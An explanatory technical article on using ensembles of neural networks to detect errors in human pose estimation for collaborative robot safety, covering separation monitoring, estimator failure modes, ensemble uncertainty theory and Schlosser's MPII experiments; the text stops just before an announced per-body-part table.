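# Ensemble-based uncertainty estimation for robots that sense people

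## How does a robot see people, and how can its sensing fail?

Ensemble-based uncertainty estimation is a way to judge how far to rely on a neural network's output. Several separately trained networks, called an ensemble, receive the same input, and software compares their outputs. It treats the outputs as reliable if they are close together, while large differences suggest that at least one network has made a mistake. Researchers have applied the method to robots that work near people. A camera and a neural network can locate a whole human body, which older safety sensors cannot do, but a network that places a worker's hand half a metre from its real position can cause an injury.

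### Robots without fences

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences because they exert large forces and people nearby cannot easily predict their movements. Fences make production rigid. Schlosser explains in *Human Pose Estimation for Robot Safety*, a dissertation defended at Karlsruhe in 2024, that the product has to leave the fenced area whenever a person must work on it and then return, so manufacturers group the robot's steps together rather than putting human steps between them. Without a fence, a person can do a step that needs dexterity partway through the robot's sequence, but no physical barrier separates the person from the robot. Some robots limit their force so that a collision injures no one, but they suit only some tasks. Any other robot must detect where people are early enough to stop before contact.

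The usual arrangement is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot according to its distance from a person. This method has moved from a separate technical specification into the robot standard ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in two operating factory cells. Each robot has an inner protective field, which ends at distance d₀, and an outer warning field, which ends at d₁. The robot runs at full speed when nobody is inside d₁. Between the two boundaries, it runs at (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀) of full speed, where d is the distance to the person, so it runs at half speed when the person is halfway between them. It stops when the person reaches d₀. The size of the inner field depends on how far the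 person and the robot can each travel before the robot comes to rest.

In most such cells the sensor is a safety laser scanner, which monitors a flat, usually horizontal area near the floor and therefore detects legs. A person standing upright and a person leaning in with an arm outstretched can produce the same reading, so the safety engineer must always assume the arm is outstretched. For a scanner mounted 30 cm above the floor, Schlosser calculates that the version of ISO 13855 then in force adds 108 cm to the required distance to allow for this. Schlosser also calculated how the scanner would compare with a hypothetical camera system that locates the whole body. When the person's arms are at their sides, the scanner forces a stop about 80 cm earlier. When one arm is stretched towards the robot, the difference falls to about 9 cm, which is too little to favour either sensor given the simplifications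 in the calculation.

Scanners also react to anything large enough that crosses the plane. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the example of an automated guided vehicle delivering parts, which makes the robot slow or stop as it would for a person. People passing through have the same effect, and each intrusion into the protective field makes the robot stop and restart. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people stood over several shifts, then proposed smaller fields based on the record. In one cell the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The camera only provided information for the engineers, and the laser scanner continued to protect people. The companies would not have allowed the installation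 otherwise.

Some certified safety systems, such as Pilz's SafetyEYE and Veo's FreeMove, already monitor a volume instead of a plane, so they can detect an outstretched arm. Schlosser thinks human pose estimation could solve both problems if it were reliable and fast enough.

### From camera image to body position

Human pose estimation means finding the positions of body points, called keypoints, in an image or in space. A common set has 17: the nose, and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles.

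The classic procedure handles one person at a time. A detector network draws a box around each person in the image. Software crops the image to each box and scales the crop to a fixed size, for example 256 × 256 pixels. A second network turns each crop into a set of heatmaps, one for each keypoint. A heatmap is a coarse grid laid over the crop, often 64 × 64 cells, and the number in each cell is a measure of how likely the keypoint is to be there. The heatmap for the left wrist should be close to zero everywhere except in a small area at the left wrist. Software then picks the cell with the highest number, converts its location back into image coordinates and reports that as the keypoint's position. The highest number often also serves as a confidence score.

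The network is trained to produce heatmaps using photographs in which people have marked the keypoints by hand. For each mark, the training software draws a small bell-shaped blob on an empty grid, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this target and the network's output. Schlosser calls the network's output values pseudo-probabilities. They look like probabilities and rise and fall roughly as probabilities should, but because the network is trained to reproduce blobs, training does not ensure that a peak of 0.9 is correct nine times out of ten.

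Other estimators skip the heatmaps and output coordinates directly. One in current use is YOLO26, described by Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26* as a family of fast vision models for computers ranging from servers to small embedded devices. Its pose version finds all the people in an image in a single pass and estimates the uncertainty of each keypoint's coordinates. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026), which describes a camera system for public safety, measured about 13 milliseconds per image for one of the larger versions on a computer small enough to fit in a robot. Meta's Sapiens2 is a much larger model. Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Sapiens2*, kept the crop and the heatmaps and scaled the network up to as many as 5 billion parameters. It locates 308 keypoints, 243 of them on the face. Such accurate models are slow. The previous generation, Sapiens,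 processed only 3.3 images a second on the graphics processor used in *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (2026). Older estimators are also still used. Bajrami and colleagues ran a lightweight version of OpenPose, and Schlosser's experiments use two well-known heatmap networks, the stacked hourglass network and HRNet.

All of this yields positions in a flat image, but a robot needs distances in space. A single image doesn't determine those distances, because many different three-dimensional poses project to the same image. One remedy is a depth camera, which measures the distance to the scene at each pixel. Bajrami and colleagues look up the depth at each keypoint's pixel and use it to compute the keypoint's position in space. Where the depth reading is invalid, as happens at edges and on shiny surfaces, they use the reading from a neighbouring pixel. The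 lookup can magnify errors, because a wrist keypoint that lands a few pixels off the arm may be assigned the depth of the wall behind it.

The other remedy is to use several cameras. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) runs YOLO26 on the left and right images of a stereo camera and triangulates, finding the point where the two lines of sight to the same wrist come closest to meeting. Extra viewpoints also help when something blocks one camera's view, but large errors can remain. *Multi-view Pose Fusion for Occlusion-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2024) tested a multi-camera method on recordings from an industrial robot cell and a laboratory. Its average error was about 14 cm per joint, even though it outperformed competing methods. The cameras were imperfectly synchronised, and large obstructions affected every viewpoint.

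Researchers usually score estimators on flat images, and for single people the common measure is PCKh, the head-based percentage of correct keypoints. A keypoint counts as correct if

‖ŷ − y‖ ≤ 0.5 · s,

where ŷ is the estimated position, y is the position a human annotator marked, and s is a length derived from a box drawn around the person's head. The score is the percentage of annotated keypoints that pass. The head makes a good ruler because its size in the image hardly changes with posture, whereas a box around the whole body can lose half its height when the person sits down. PCKh is the official measure for the MPII Human Pose dataset, a collection of about 25,000 images on which much of the work on pose errors rests. For safety purposes it is a blunt instrument. A wrist just outside the limit and a wrist on the wrong side of the room count as the same mistake, and the limit itself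 depends on a human annotation that no robot has while it is running.

### How the sensing fails

Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, sorted the errors of the two leading pose estimators of 2016 by type. About 75% of the keypoints were as good as a human annotator's. Their categories for the rest still cover most of what goes wrong with a single image, but on a robot, a result can also arrive too late. Whether an error is dangerous depends mainly on its direction. Errors that make a person seem farther away than they are let the robot move too fast, while errors in the other direction waste time.

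A pose estimator can put a keypoint in the wrong place. For example, when a worker's gloved hand reaches in front of a machine of the same colour, the wrist heatmap may peak on a handle some way behind the hand. The calculated distance between the robot and the hand is then too large, and the robot keeps its speed. If the handle were on the robot's side of the hand, the robot would stop unnecessarily. Small displacements were the most frequent in Ronchi and Perona's data, but large ones reduced the estimators' accuracy the most.

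The estimator can **swap left and right**, most often with legs, which often hide one another and offer few visual cues to tell them apart. If it swaps the two ankles completely, the points in space stay the same, and so does the shortest distance to the robot. A partial swap is dangerous because both ankle keypoints land on the same leg and the other leg disappears from the robot's map. The estimator can also assign one person's wrist to a colleague standing next to them, which may leave the real wrist unrecorded.

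**The detector can miss a person entirely.** For example, it may draw no box around a mechanic who is crouching behind a pallet with only a shoulder showing. This is the worst case, because the robot has no distance to calculate and gets the same result as it would from an empty room. A single missing keypoint on a detected person is less serious, since software can notice the gap and slow the robot. Mobile robots miss people more often. *GloPro* (Schaefer, Henning and Leutenegger, 2023) lists severe occlusions, failed detections and people drifting out of view among the ordinary difficulties of a moving camera.

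A robot can mistake an object for a person. For example, its estimator may find shoulders and elbows in a coat on a stand. The robot then slows down when it doesn't need to, which reduces production.

**Results can arrive too late.** The reported positions may be correct for a moment that has already passed. Safety standards assume that a hand can move at 2 metres per second. Such a hand travels less than 3 cm during the 13 milliseconds YOLO26 needs for an image, but about 60 cm between results at 3.3 images a second. Schlosser's calculation assumes 30 results a second, so the hand can travel another 6.67 cm for every result that fails to arrive. Engineers can enlarge the safety distance to cover a delay with a known upper limit, which only slows the work, but an unexpected delay endangers people. Estimators that work crop by crop are a problem because they take longer with more people in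 view, and so are slowest when the area is most crowded.

### Uncertainty and misplaced confidence

The estimator would be much more useful if it could flag its own bad results. Whether it can do so depends on where the error comes from, and researchers distinguish two sources.

Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the input itself. If a worker's hand is inside a cardboard box, the image does not show where the wrist is, and further training cannot add that information. Blur and camera noise have the same effect. A network can learn to recognise these situations because its training photographs contain many hidden and blurred limbs. GloPro, for example, outputs a spread of possible positions for hidden body parts.

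Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from what the network has not learned. If its training set included only a few people kneeling under a conveyor belt, its estimate for a kneeling worker may be poor even when the robot's camera has a sharp, well-lit view. More such examples would reduce the uncertainty. A different network design or a better training run might also reduce it, because both affect what the network learns.

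An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the network was trained on. For example, a robot with a ceiling-mounted camera constantly receives such inputs if its estimator was trained on photographs taken at eye level. Model uncertainty should be high for these inputs, and Thumm and colleagues warn that learned estimators can fail catastrophically on them.

Calibration is the match between confidence scores and actual success rates. If a robot collects 1,000 wrist positions, each with a score of 0.9, and the scores are well calibrated, about 100 of those positions are wrong. If 300 are wrong, the estimator is overconfident, and an engineer who relied on the score has accepted three times as many errors as intended. Ronchi and Perona found that both estimators they tested gave many detections a high score but a poor position, or a low score but a good position. Calibration also depends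 on the kind of data, so a score that is well calibrated on holiday photographs may not be on images from a factory floor.

A score can be high when the position is wrong because the peak of a heatmap reflects how strongly a patch of the image resembles the patterns the network associates with a keypoint. A right ankle looks very much like a left ankle, so the left-ankle heatmap can show a tall, clean peak on the wrong leg. Unfamiliar images cause a more basic problem. Training shapes the network's output on images like those in the training set and leaves its output on other images largely to chance. Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to lower its peaks when an image is unfamiliar. Schlosser notes the same weakness in networks that classify images, which can assign a high probability to a wrong class when the training data represented the input poorly or not at all.

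Estimators with a separate uncertainty output, such as YOLO26, can also be unreliable, because they learn that output from the same training images. Thumm and colleagues observe that on out-of-distribution inputs, the actual error tends to grow faster than the predicted uncertainty. The same network produces both the position and the uncertainty, and an unusual image can make the position wrong while the uncertainty stays at a normal level.

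## Why does disagreement between networks reveal errors?

A network's own confidence score can stay high when its estimate is wrong, so the software compares the estimate with one from a second, separately trained network. If one network places a worker's elbow at pixel 210 and the other places it at pixel 260, at least one of them is wrong by 25 pixels or more. The software can detect this error without having the elbow's true position. The comparison can still miss errors, because both networks may place the elbow at the same wrong pixel.

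### How a deep ensemble works

Researchers have combined neural networks since about 1990, mainly to make them more accurate. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell also used the combined networks to estimate uncertainty, and their method is now the usual starting point.

Each network in the recipe outputs two numbers for every quantity it estimates: the estimate itself, μ, and a variance, σ², which describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. For each training example with correct value y, training reduces the penalty

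(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term increases with σ, while the second increases with the error and decreases with σ. If the estimate is 10 pixels off, the penalty is 13.2 when σ is 2 pixels, 2.8 when σ is 10 and 3.9 when σ is 50, so the network's penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of its errors. Statisticians call this kind of penalty a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average no predicted distribution scores better than the true one.

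The engineer then trains several such networks, five by default. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the full training set in a different random order. An older technique called bagging instead trains each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

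At run time all M members process the same image. The combined estimate μ* is the average of their estimates, and the combined variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The first term is the average of the members' own variances. It represents data uncertainty, because each network has learned from its training photographs how much error blur or occlusion usually causes. The second term is the variance of the members' estimates, or their disagreement. It represents model uncertainty, because networks trained on the same photographs can only differ where those photographs did not determine the answer.

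For example, three members estimate an elbow's position at 210, 214 and 260 pixels, with standard deviations of 5, 6 and 5. The average position is 228. The average of the members' variances is (25 + 36 + 25)/3, or about 29, and the variance of their position estimates is (18² + 14² + 32²)/3, or about 515. The total is about 543, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 23 pixels, compared with at most 6 for any single member. Almost all of the ensemble's uncertainty comes from disagreement between members, which can't be calculated from one member's output.

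Heatmap networks like those in Schlosser's experiments do not output a variance, so an ensemble of them gives only the second term, the disagreement between networks, unless software derives a variance from the shape of the heatmap. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted networks to 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, disagreement between networks that output no variance measured uncertainty less well than a learned variance did.

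### What a wide spread proves

Some two decades before deep ensembles, Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an equation that ties disagreement to error. For a quantity with correct value y,

(μ* − y)² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby called the spread "ambiguity", so the equation is known as the ambiguity decomposition. It holds because each member's error is its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives two squared terms and a cross term, which is zero because the members' deviations from their average add up to zero.

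If the elbow in the example is really at 212, the members' errors are −2, 2 and 48 pixels, and their average squared error is 771. Subtracting the spread gives 771 − 515 = 256. This is the squared error of the average position, 228, which is 16 pixels off.

A working robot can't calculate the members' average squared error (771) or the squared error of their average (256), because both depend on the true position, but it can calculate their spread (515). The squared error of the average cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is never smaller than their spread. Wherever the elbow is, the members' average squared error is therefore at least 515, and at least one member is about 23 pixels or more from the elbow. A wide spread proves that at least one member is wrong, but it doesn't show which one or prove that the average is wrong. If the elbow were at 228, the average would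 be exactly right, and rejecting it would be a false alarm.

Agreement between networks does not show that they are right. Suppose the elbow is still at 212 and the members place it at 260, 262 and 264. Their spread is less than 3, but their average squared error is 2,503 and their average position is 50 pixels off. Three members that had each found the elbow to within 2 pixels could produce the same spread. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that networks with a strong common bias agree even on inputs outside the training set.

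Agreement can still be good evidence if the members seldom make the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 random points from a square wave and found that the error and the spread were strongly but not perfectly correlated. They also tried selecting each new training example by taking, from 800 random inputs, the one that produced the widest spread. An ensemble trained this way learned the square wave significantly better than one trained on random examples, so the spread must often have been wide where the networks had most to learn. How far this holds for images of people has to be measured.

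### When the output is a probability

Some networks output a probability instead of a position, for example the probability that part of an image contains a person. The usual measure of uncertainty is then entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the probability is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability is 0.5. To separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, software averages the members' probabilities and takes the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty. It then averages the members' individual entropies to get the data uncertainty. The difference between the two is the model uncertainty, also called mutual information. The table shows three pairs of members, with all entropies in bits.

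| Members' probabilities of a person | Average probability | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so it cannot distinguish them. Members that output 0.95 and 0.05 have learned different things about this kind of image, and more training examples of that kind should help. When both members output 0.5, the image probably does not show whether a person is there, and a second camera would help more. This difference matters to the engineer who maintains the system, but it matters less for the robot's behavior, because the robot should slow down in both cases. If both members missed a mechanic crouching behind a pallet, the result would be the third row, where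 every measure is low.

### Why the networks differ most on unfamiliar images

The method depends on separately trained networks giving different answers when they are wrong. Training makes the networks agree on the training photographs, where they all have to reproduce the same marks, but does much less to make them agree on other images.

A model with two weights shows why ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero in the example and w₂ therefore has no effect on the error. Each member keeps the random w₂ it started with. All members predict 3 for the training input (1, 0), but for the unfamiliar input (1, 2) each predicts 3 + 2w₂, so their predictions differ.

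*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. The variance of the members' predictions equals the variance of the starting weights times the squared length of the part of the input that the training examples do not cover. When the examples cover an input fully, the members agree exactly.

Deep networks are not linear, and they can also vary because training can end in many different solutions that fit the data about equally well. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from different random starts. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their weights had almost nothing in common and they often assigned different classes to the same image. Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network, for instance by randomly switching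 off parts of it or adding noise to its weights. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original. The gap between the two approaches grew with the difficulty of the task and the power of the network. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that the success of deep ensembles is commonly attributed to each member settling in its own basin, a region of weights where the training error is low, with different basins holding networks that behave differently.

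None of this ensures that the members differ enough. Suppose the correct value of w₂ in the two-weight model is 10, so the right answer for the input (1, 2) is 23. If the engineer draws the starting weights from a narrow range around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, all members predict about 3 and their predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.2. With a starting standard deviation of 5, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 10. This difference comes entirely from the engineer's choice of starting standard deviation, since the training data and the true answer are the same in both cases.

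### Does disagreement measure model uncertainty?

Bayesian statistics offers a definition of model uncertainty that does not depend on such settings in the same way. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of weights, and uses the training data to update the prior to a posterior. The model uncertainty of a prediction is how much the prediction varies across the posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large network, so many researchers regard the members of an ensemble as a few approximate samples from it. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) takes this view of deep ensembles and interprets agreement between members as low model uncertainty. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) also classes deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian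 inference, but warns that the members can lose their diversity.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They pointed out that Bayesian averaging is a way to find the true model, on the assumption that it is among the candidates. An ensemble combines several models, which can help when none of them is true.

Work on robots often assumes the Bayesian interpretation. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) control a laboratory robot arm with 15 networks and switch to a simple rule-based controller when the networks' commands differ too much. They describe the ensemble as approximating a posterior and present the link between disagreement and error as a hypothesis. In *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025) use an ensemble to estimate the risk of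 each point a mobile robot could head for in a crowd. If the members' estimates differ by more than a fixed threshold, the software treats the input as out-of-distribution and discards the point.

Jain and Bates (2025) give the most careful defence of this practice in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They consider a more computationally demanding ensemble, in which every member trains on a randomly reweighted version of the data, and prove that its mutual information approaches the Bayesian value as the training set grows. They then split this mutual information into a part caused by the reweighting and a part caused by random starts and random ordering. A deep ensemble has only the second source of randomness, so its usefulness depends on how large the second part is.

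Training randomness accounted for more of the uncertainty than the data did in all four classification tasks tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, the part due to the data was on average only 11% as large as the part due to training randomness. On a medical dataset with 900 training images, it was 66% as large. A company that adapts a pose estimator with a few hundred photographs from its own factory is closer to the medical case, so its ensemble would leave out more of the uncertainty. Deep ensembles also ranked the test images in nearly the same order as the training-randomness part did, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97, which is reassuring because a robot mainly needs to identify the doubtful images.

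The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights would give exactly the right probabilities, which Jain and Bates concede may be unrealistic for deep networks. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show a case where training does not reach the right answer. They fitted a ten-member ensemble to a curve that oscillates rapidly on its left side and has almost no noise there. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, kept the members from following the oscillations, so they were all wrong in a similar way and disagreed little. The variance each member predicted increased to account for the error, so the error appeared as data uncertainty.

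A robot that checked only the disagreement would have accepted these estimates, but one that checked the combined variance could have been warned. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an ensemble's model uncertainty as a lower bound and testing for bias separately on held-out data. The ambiguity decomposition supports this advice because the spread sets a minimum for the members' error but no maximum.

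Young makes a stronger objection, arguing that disagreement reflects how the engineer trained the networks and that the formula for disagreement does not include model uncertainty. In one experiment with simulated problems, a coin toss decides whether the probability of "yes" is 0.9 or 0.1, and nothing in the networks' input reveals the result. Samples from the true posterior would be split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, with a mutual information of 0.368 nats (about 0.53 bits). Early in training, the disagreement within ensembles of eight networks was 0.231 nats. By the end it had fallen to 0.00035 because all the networks had learned the best single answer, 0.5, even though the true model uncertainty was 0.368 throughout.

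The result is more damaging to the Bayesian reading than to a robot's warning system. When every member outputs 0.5, the total entropy is at its maximum, as in the second row of the table above, so a robot that checks total entropy would still slow down. The experiment also concerns networks trained across many simulated problems, whereas Young considers the linear formula closer to an ordinary ensemble, trained once on one dataset.

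In that linear setting, the ensemble's variance equals the Bayesian variance times a constant that depends on the scale of the starting weights. The constant can be enormous or tiny, so the size of the variance alone means little. But the constant doesn't change which inputs have the most uncertainty, and an engineer can allow for it by choosing the threshold from recorded data. Jones and colleagues set their thresholds this way, based on how much the networks differed during successful runs. It is less clear whether deep networks preserve this ranking as well.

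### Could one larger network do the same job?

Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and an engineer could instead use that computing to run a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the larger network would be worse in any way. They trained ensembles of image classifiers and compared how the ensembles behaved on ordinary test images and on shifted datasets, which show the same classes but come from other sources or have added blur and noise.

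The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as the theory predicts. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the members' own uncertainty was equal, the extra disagreement almost disappeared, leaving differences of a few percentage points at most. On these images, disagreement added little information beyond the members' individual uncertainty. An exact Bayesian model still had a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment, so Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior.

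Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single wider network. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They also tended to improve on one small network for the same images. The correlation between their per-image gains was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. By the ambiguity decomposition, the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member exactly equals the variance among the members' predictions. Abe and colleagues therefore interpret disagreement as an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the answer.

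Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study random-feature models, simplified networks in which training changes only the last layer. They prove that if each member of an ensemble has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members is identical to one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between a member and that model. This variance has a Bayesian meaning only if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. In experiments with a common type of non-Gaussian feature, it differed substantially from the Bayesian uncertainty. Real neural networks behaved similarly in the paper's tests, though the pattern was less pronounced.

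These results weaken the case for using ensembles to improve accuracy, though Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a dependable way to improve a network and note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. The comparison is also incomplete for a robot, because a larger network produces only one position for the elbow, which can be checked only against the network's own confidence score. The tests used classifiers, which are trained to output probabilities, whereas the peak of a heatmap is a much looser measure of confidence.

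Disagreement is also useful in practice when interpreted in terms of larger networks. A wide spread means that a larger network would probably put the elbow somewhere else, which is reason enough to distrust the present estimate. The spread does not reveal mistakes that a larger network would also make.

Using larger networks as ensemble members could weaken the signal. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when the members are themselves ensembles, their disagreement vanishes as each one grows. If every member in the elbow example were the average of ten independent networks, a variance of 515 would fall to about 51, while any error common to all the networks would stay the same size. The paper links this effect to large single networks, which may behave like many smaller ones combined. An engineer who switches to larger models should therefore not keep the old threshold,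 since the new members may differ by only a few pixels on images where the old ones differed by twenty.

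## How well does an ensemble catch errors in human pose estimation?

An ensemble helps a robot only if its members tend to disagree when they are wrong and agree when they are right. In *Using Diverse Neural Networks for Safer Human Pose Estimation*, Schlosser and Ledermann (2020) ran different networks on the same image of people and rejected any keypoint that the networks placed too far apart. Two networks together let through less than half as many wrong keypoints as either did alone, but they also rejected many correct ones. Schlosser's 2024 dissertation describes the method and results in detail. The International Organization for Standardization later used the work in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems.

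### Correct, false and uncertain keypoints

PCKh, the usual score, counts every keypoint as either correct or wrong, but software that can reject a keypoint needs a third outcome. Schlosser calls an accepted keypoint correct if it lies within the PCKh limit and false if it lies outside, and calls any rejected keypoint uncertain. Only false keypoints are dangerous, because the software has missed the error and the robot then relies on a wrong position. Uncertain keypoints are either errors that the software caught or false alarms.

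Software could avoid every false keypoint by rejecting all keypoints, so the percentage of false keypoints means little without the percentage of correct ones. When the software rejects a keypoint, Schlosser expects another safety measure to either stop the robot or safely bridge the time until the next accepted result, but a robot that constantly needed these measures would be of little use.

The software may use only the coordinates that the networks output for a single image, so the method works with almost any pose estimator, including those that don't produce heatmaps.

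Safety engineers often protect against hardware faults by duplicating a component and comparing the two outputs, but duplicating a pose estimator does not reveal its mistakes, because a trained network normally performs the same arithmetic every time. If one copy puts a worker's wrist on a door handle, the other does too, and the comparison finds no difference. Another technique, called diversity, uses two different implementations to do the same job. IEC 61508-7, part of a general standard on functional safety, lists it as a measure against software errors. Schlosser regards a network's architecture and training as its implementation, so networks that differ in both should make fewer of the same mistakes.

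Software can also get several answers with less computation by running one network on several altered versions of the image, or by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Schlosser decided against both methods because every answer would still come from one architecture, and a weakness in that architecture could affect them all.

### How the comparison works

The ensemble has K networks, where K is at least two. Each receives the same image of one person and outputs a position for every keypoint. The software then takes one keypoint at a time, say the left wrist, and measures the distance between every pair of positions. Two networks give one distance and three networks give three. The software accepts the wrist only if every pair satisfies

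‖ŷₖ − ŷₗ‖ ≤ 0.5 · ŝ,

where ŷₖ and ŷₗ are the positions from networks k and l, and ŝ is an estimate of the head-based length s in the PCKh formula. The final position is the average of all K positions. If two networks place the left ankle on different legs, the average falls between the legs, where there is no ankle, but the distance between the two positions will usually be large enough for the software to reject it.

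The software does not take a majority vote, so with a limit of 23 pixels it would reject an elbow that three networks place at 210, 214 and 260 pixels, even though two of them nearly agree.

Acceptance does not guarantee that the average is correct. If all the networks are within the PCKh limit, their average is too, because a circle contains the average of any points inside it. If one of two networks is correct and the other is not, the average can fall on either side of the limit. The correct network is at most 0.5 · s from the true position, and the average is at most 0.25 · s from that network's position, provided ŝ is no larger than s, so the average is at most 0.75 · s from the true position. If the average for an accepted wrist is much farther away than this, both networks must be wrong.

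### How the software sets the limit

In the benchmark, s is 0.6 times the diagonal of a box an annotator drew around the person's head. For a box 24 cm high and 18 cm wide, the diagonal is 30 cm, s is 18 cm and the PCKh limit is 9 cm. A working robot has no such box. Another network could detect the head, but the robot would have no way to check its mistakes, and a box that was too large would loosen the limit for every keypoint. Schlosser instead calculates ŝ from keypoints the ensemble already provides. He aims to keep ŝ no larger than s, because a limit that is too loose can let errors through, while one that is too tight only causes extra rejections.

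Schlosser uses both the distance from the upper neck to the top of the head and the distance between the shoulders. The first is usually shorter than the head box's diagonal, because both keypoints usually lie inside the box. If a worker leans towards the camera, the neck and the top of the head can lie on almost the same line of sight, so their distance in the image shrinks towards zero. If the software used only this distance, it would then reject nearly everything. The distance between the shoulders is about twice the height of the head, according to a standard model of body proportions. The two distances are very unlikely to shrink to almost zero at the same time, because the torso prevents the head from lining up with both shoulders.

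Each network supplies its own head length and shoulder width. The software averages the networks' values for each length, but discards a length if the largest value is more than 50% above the smallest. It then calculates

ŝ = max(0.6 · head length, 0.3 · shoulder width, 25 pixels).

The 25 pixels are a fallback for when the networks disagree about both lengths. Schlosser calculated this value by averaging the smallest 5% of s values in the training and validation data.

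Suppose two networks measure a worker's head at 60 and 66 pixels and the shoulders at 150 and 160. The averages are 63 and 155, so the three candidates are 37.8, 46.5 and 25 pixels. The software uses the largest, 46.5, and accepts a wrist if the networks place it within about 23 pixels of each other.

On the test images, ŝ was no larger than s in 95.37% of cases and more than 50% too large in only 0.24%. About one person in 22 had a looser limit than intended. Some of these cases are unavoidable because the 25-pixel fallback is an average of small values. Some people have an s below 25, and ŝ is always too large for them. The fallback value also depends on how large people appear in MPII's images, so an engineer with a different camera would have to calculate a new one.

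### What the ensemble caught

The annotations for the MPII dataset's official test images are private, so Schlosser tested the ensemble on about 3,000 examples that other researchers had set aside from the public training data. The main pair was an hourglass network, which repeatedly shrinks and enlarges its internal representation of the image, and an HRNet, which processes several resolutions side by side. Calling them "diverse" overstates their differences, because both output heatmaps and both trained on the same photographs with almost the same procedure.

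Alone, the hourglass network placed 87.1% of keypoints correctly and 12.9% wrongly, and HRNet placed 85.4% correctly and 14.6% wrongly. Together they placed 81.7% correctly and 6.1% wrongly, and the software rejected the other 12.2% as uncertain. Of the 87.8% of keypoints that the software accepted, 6.9% were wrong. At these rates, an image with all 16 of a person's MPII keypoints would contain about two rejected keypoints and one wrong keypoint that was accepted.

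Using an estimated limit had little effect on these figures. When Schlosser used the annotated s instead of ŝ, the ensemble produced 82.8% correct and 6.6% false keypoints. The estimated limits were slightly tighter, which reduced false keypoints by half a percentage point and correct ones by about one point.

Schlosser reports that the ensemble eliminated 1.84 false keypoints for every correct one lost. This ratio compares the ensemble with the hourglass network for false keypoints but with HRNet for correct ones. Compared with the hourglass network alone, the ensemble removed 6.8 percentage points of false keypoints and lost 5.4 points of correct ones, a ratio of 1.26. Compared with HRNet alone, it removed 8.5 points and lost 3.7, a ratio of 2.30. The hourglass network is the more useful baseline because it is the more accurate of the two, so an engineer who could run only one would choose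 it. Against that baseline, a little over half of the keypoints the ensemble rejected were false and the rest were correct.

The results differ greatly between body parts, which the averages don't show. The table gives percentages of all annotated keypoints of each kind, except for the last column, which gives the percentage of accepted keypoints that were wrong.

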